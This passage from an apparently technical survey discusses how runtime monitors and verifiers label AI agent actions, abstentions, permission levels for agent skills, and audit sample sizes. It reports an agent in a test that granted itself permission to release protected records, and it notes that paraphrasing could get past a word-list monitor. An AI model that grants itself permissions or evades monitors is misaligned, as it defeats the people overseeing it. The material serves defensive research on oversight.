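"Presumably" means that the verdict came from a heuristic, such as a list of suspicious words, rather than an exact rule. An action's combined verdict is the worst of its individual verdicts. If its destination and timing pass exact checks but its content passes only a heuristic one, the whole action is "presumably satisfied". *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a similar rule for chains of reasoning, in which a claim takes the weakest status among the claims it depends on.

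This prevents a weak verdict from being overlooked because of a strong one, but the combined label is not a probability. If an answer depends on ten independent claims, each "presumably satisfied" and 95% likely to be true, it gets the same label as a single such claim, even though all ten are true only about 60% of the time.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the four verdicts in simulations of an agent that arranges medical evacuations. Without a monitor, all nine attacks they designed succeeded. In one attack, only the word list identified a casualty's record as protected, so the verdict on releasing it was "presumably violated". Under a policy that refused definite violations and referred presumptive ones to a person, only this attack counted as a success (11%). Under a policy that refused both, no attack succeeded. Neither policy refused any of the nine legitimate runs.

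The 11% is a worst case, because it counts the referred action as a success whatever the person would have decided. With only nine attacks, the 95% interval for the success rate runs up to 29.9% even if none succeeds. A larger set of randomised scenarios, also with no successful attacks, lowered that limit to 1.8%, but the researchers generated them from the same families of attack. They acknowledge that an attacker could get past the word list by paraphrasing.

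Both policies let "presumably satisfied" actions through. That can be acceptable if the pipeline has an error budget, but if no unsafe action may get through, it has to treat "presumably satisfied" actions as undecided and block them.

A label can also be lost when a result is passed to software with fewer verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues ran some of their rules on MonPoly, an existing monitoring program with only two verdicts, and it reported the presumptive violation as a definite one. That errs on the side of caution, but the same loss of detail could turn "presumably satisfied" into "satisfied".

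The source of the evidence matters as well as the source of the verdict. In another test, the agent could call the tool that grants permission to release records, so it granted itself permission, and the timing check accepted that permission. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any issued by the agent.

### Abstaining when the answer happens to be right

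A typed abstention records why there is no verdict, in a fixed form that a program can act on, as Bedrock's result types do. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, which takes this approach to answering questions about tables. A language model looks up values with trusted tools and writes a proof that its answer follows from them. Only the proof checker Lean can label an answer VERIFIED. Evidence also has three lower grades, and software can lower a grade but never raise it.

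In one case, a question required a type of calculation that nobody had approved for that table. Lean rejected every proof, and EG-VAR abstained, naming the statement it had failed to prove. A baseline with the same tools ran the wrong calculation and happened to get the right answer. An accuracy score would favour the baseline, but the baseline's answer will look just as good the next time the wrong calculation gives a wrong number. An operator can respond to EG-VAR's abstention by approving the missing calculation.

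On 120 questions with formal statements prepared in advance, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly and the baseline answered 114. When Claude Sonnet had to write the formal statements itself, four of the roughly 110 answers labelled VERIFIED had proofs of the wrong statement. One question asked how many hurricanes occurred in September. The table's entries had the form "September 1979", but the model's statement required an exact match with "September", so the proved answer was 9 instead of the correct 19.

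In another of the four, the model's notes recorded a filter by country that was missing from its formal statement. A program could catch that mismatch, but the case is a good reason not to accept a model's account of its choices as provenance.

Even the prepared statements depended on model judgment. One model drafted them, along with the rules that connect each table's cells to claims about the world. A second model reviewed them, and Lean checked their form. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but edited no individual entry. So VERIFIED means Lean checked the proof, but the meaning of the statement depends on the two models' judgment. A designer could record the proof check and the models' judgment under separate labels.

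### Summaries that turn an abstention into advice

People often see a language model's summary of a verdict instead of the verdict. The summary can easily turn "We could not establish that the discount raises sales" into "consider a moderate discount". *F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) describes a retail assistant built to prevent this. The assistant estimates the effect of a price cut with three statistical methods and returns "recommend", "do not recommend" or "abstain". A language model then explains the result, under instructions never to turn an abstention into advice. A fixed program compares the explanation with the latest tool result and replaces the explanation with a refusal if it leaves out an abstention or an error.

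In a test with 24 questions, eight results were abstentions or errors, and all eight explanations reported them correctly. With only eight cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The test also did not include a run without the replacement rule, so it does not show whether the program prevented any failures or the model would have reported all eight correctly anyway.

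A model judge scored how well the answers did what the user had asked. Answers to requests for the best way to raise sales, which the assistant had rightly refused for lack of data, averaged only 0.438 out of 1. After Dey told the judge to count a justified refusal as relevant, the average for all 24 answers was 1.0. Training an assistant on the original score would reward it for giving advice when it should have abstained.

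### Do labels change anything?

A label has no effect unless a later decision depends on it. In Jeon's release gate, the software labelled the missing tests "unavailable", but the rule that decided the release did not use the label. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead, from an effective gate, which stops the action.

The remedy is to make permissions depend on the labels. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill lists the kinds of action it needs, and its verification level determines which irreversible actions a person must approve.

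| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions that need the normal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list | Those not on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents prompted to be destructive | Those not on the list |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill keeps to its list | Those not on the list |

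The agent cannot raise a skill's level or change the skill without approval, and a changed skill has to be verified again. But the table also shows a weakness: the last three levels need the same approvals, so most of a skill's freedom comes from a signer's opinion. From "tested" upwards, the software also ends the session if the log doesn't match the actual changes. A designer who wants the stronger levels to matter could limit "declared" skills to reversible changes.

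Metere tested the comparison between the log and the actual changes to files in 27,000 simulated runs. It raised no false alarms in 5,400 clean runs and caught the fault in all 21,600 runs where the software had planted one, such as a change missing from the log. The comparison is designed to catch these faults, and it would not detect harmful text written to an approved file. The tests did not measure whether the levels reduce the number of approval requests or make people review them more carefully.

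### How many acceptances to audit

Labels also let a designer choose which acceptances to audit. In the example of 10,000 actions, the strong check accepts 7,920 safe actions, and the fallback judge accepts 1,710 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones. About 1 in 1,000 of all acceptances is wrong, compared with 1 in 172 of the judge's. The overall rate hides this difference, as it did for Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier.

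Audits use the same arithmetic as calibrating a threshold. If auditors examine n randomly chosen acceptances and find none wrong, the share of acceptances that are wrong is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, auditors must therefore examine about 3,000 acceptances and find none wrong, or about 4,740 and find only one wrong.

The 3,000 audits have to come from the source in question. The next table shows what happens if auditors instead draw 3,000 cases from all acceptances, over several batches like the one in the example.

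| | Strong check | Fallback judge | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances per batch | 7,920 | 1,720 | 9,640 |
| Expected number in the sample | 2,465 | 535 | 3,000 |
| Upper limit if none is wrong | 0.12% | 0.56% | 0.10% |

The sample supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole pipeline, but only about 1 in 180 for the judge. If the judge gave 1% of acceptances, the sample would contain about 30 of them, and the limit for the judge would be nearly 10%. Auditors would then need a sample of about 300,000 to get 3,000 of the judge's acceptances. If each verdict is labeled with the check that gave it, they can draw all 3,000 from the judge's acceptances.

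Some fallbacks can have a looser limit than 1 in 1,000. The error budget in the example allows the judge 9.92 wrong acceptances per batch, or 0.58% of its 1,720. About 520 audits without a failure are enough to support that limit. At five minutes each, they would take about 43 hours, compared with 250 hours for 3,000 audits.

This bound assumes that auditors recognise every wrong acceptance. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. Auditors therefore need more time and better evidence than the reviewers whose decisions they check.

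Acceptances labeled as coming from the strong check also need audits, since some labels may be wrong. Rerunning the check is often enough to find these mistakes. After a fault in its software setup, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* resubmitted all 7,217 stored proofs to Lean with a corrected filter, which also looks for commands that stand in for a missing proof. Lean confirmed every one. A rerun shows that the label is correct, but not that the formal statement was the right one.
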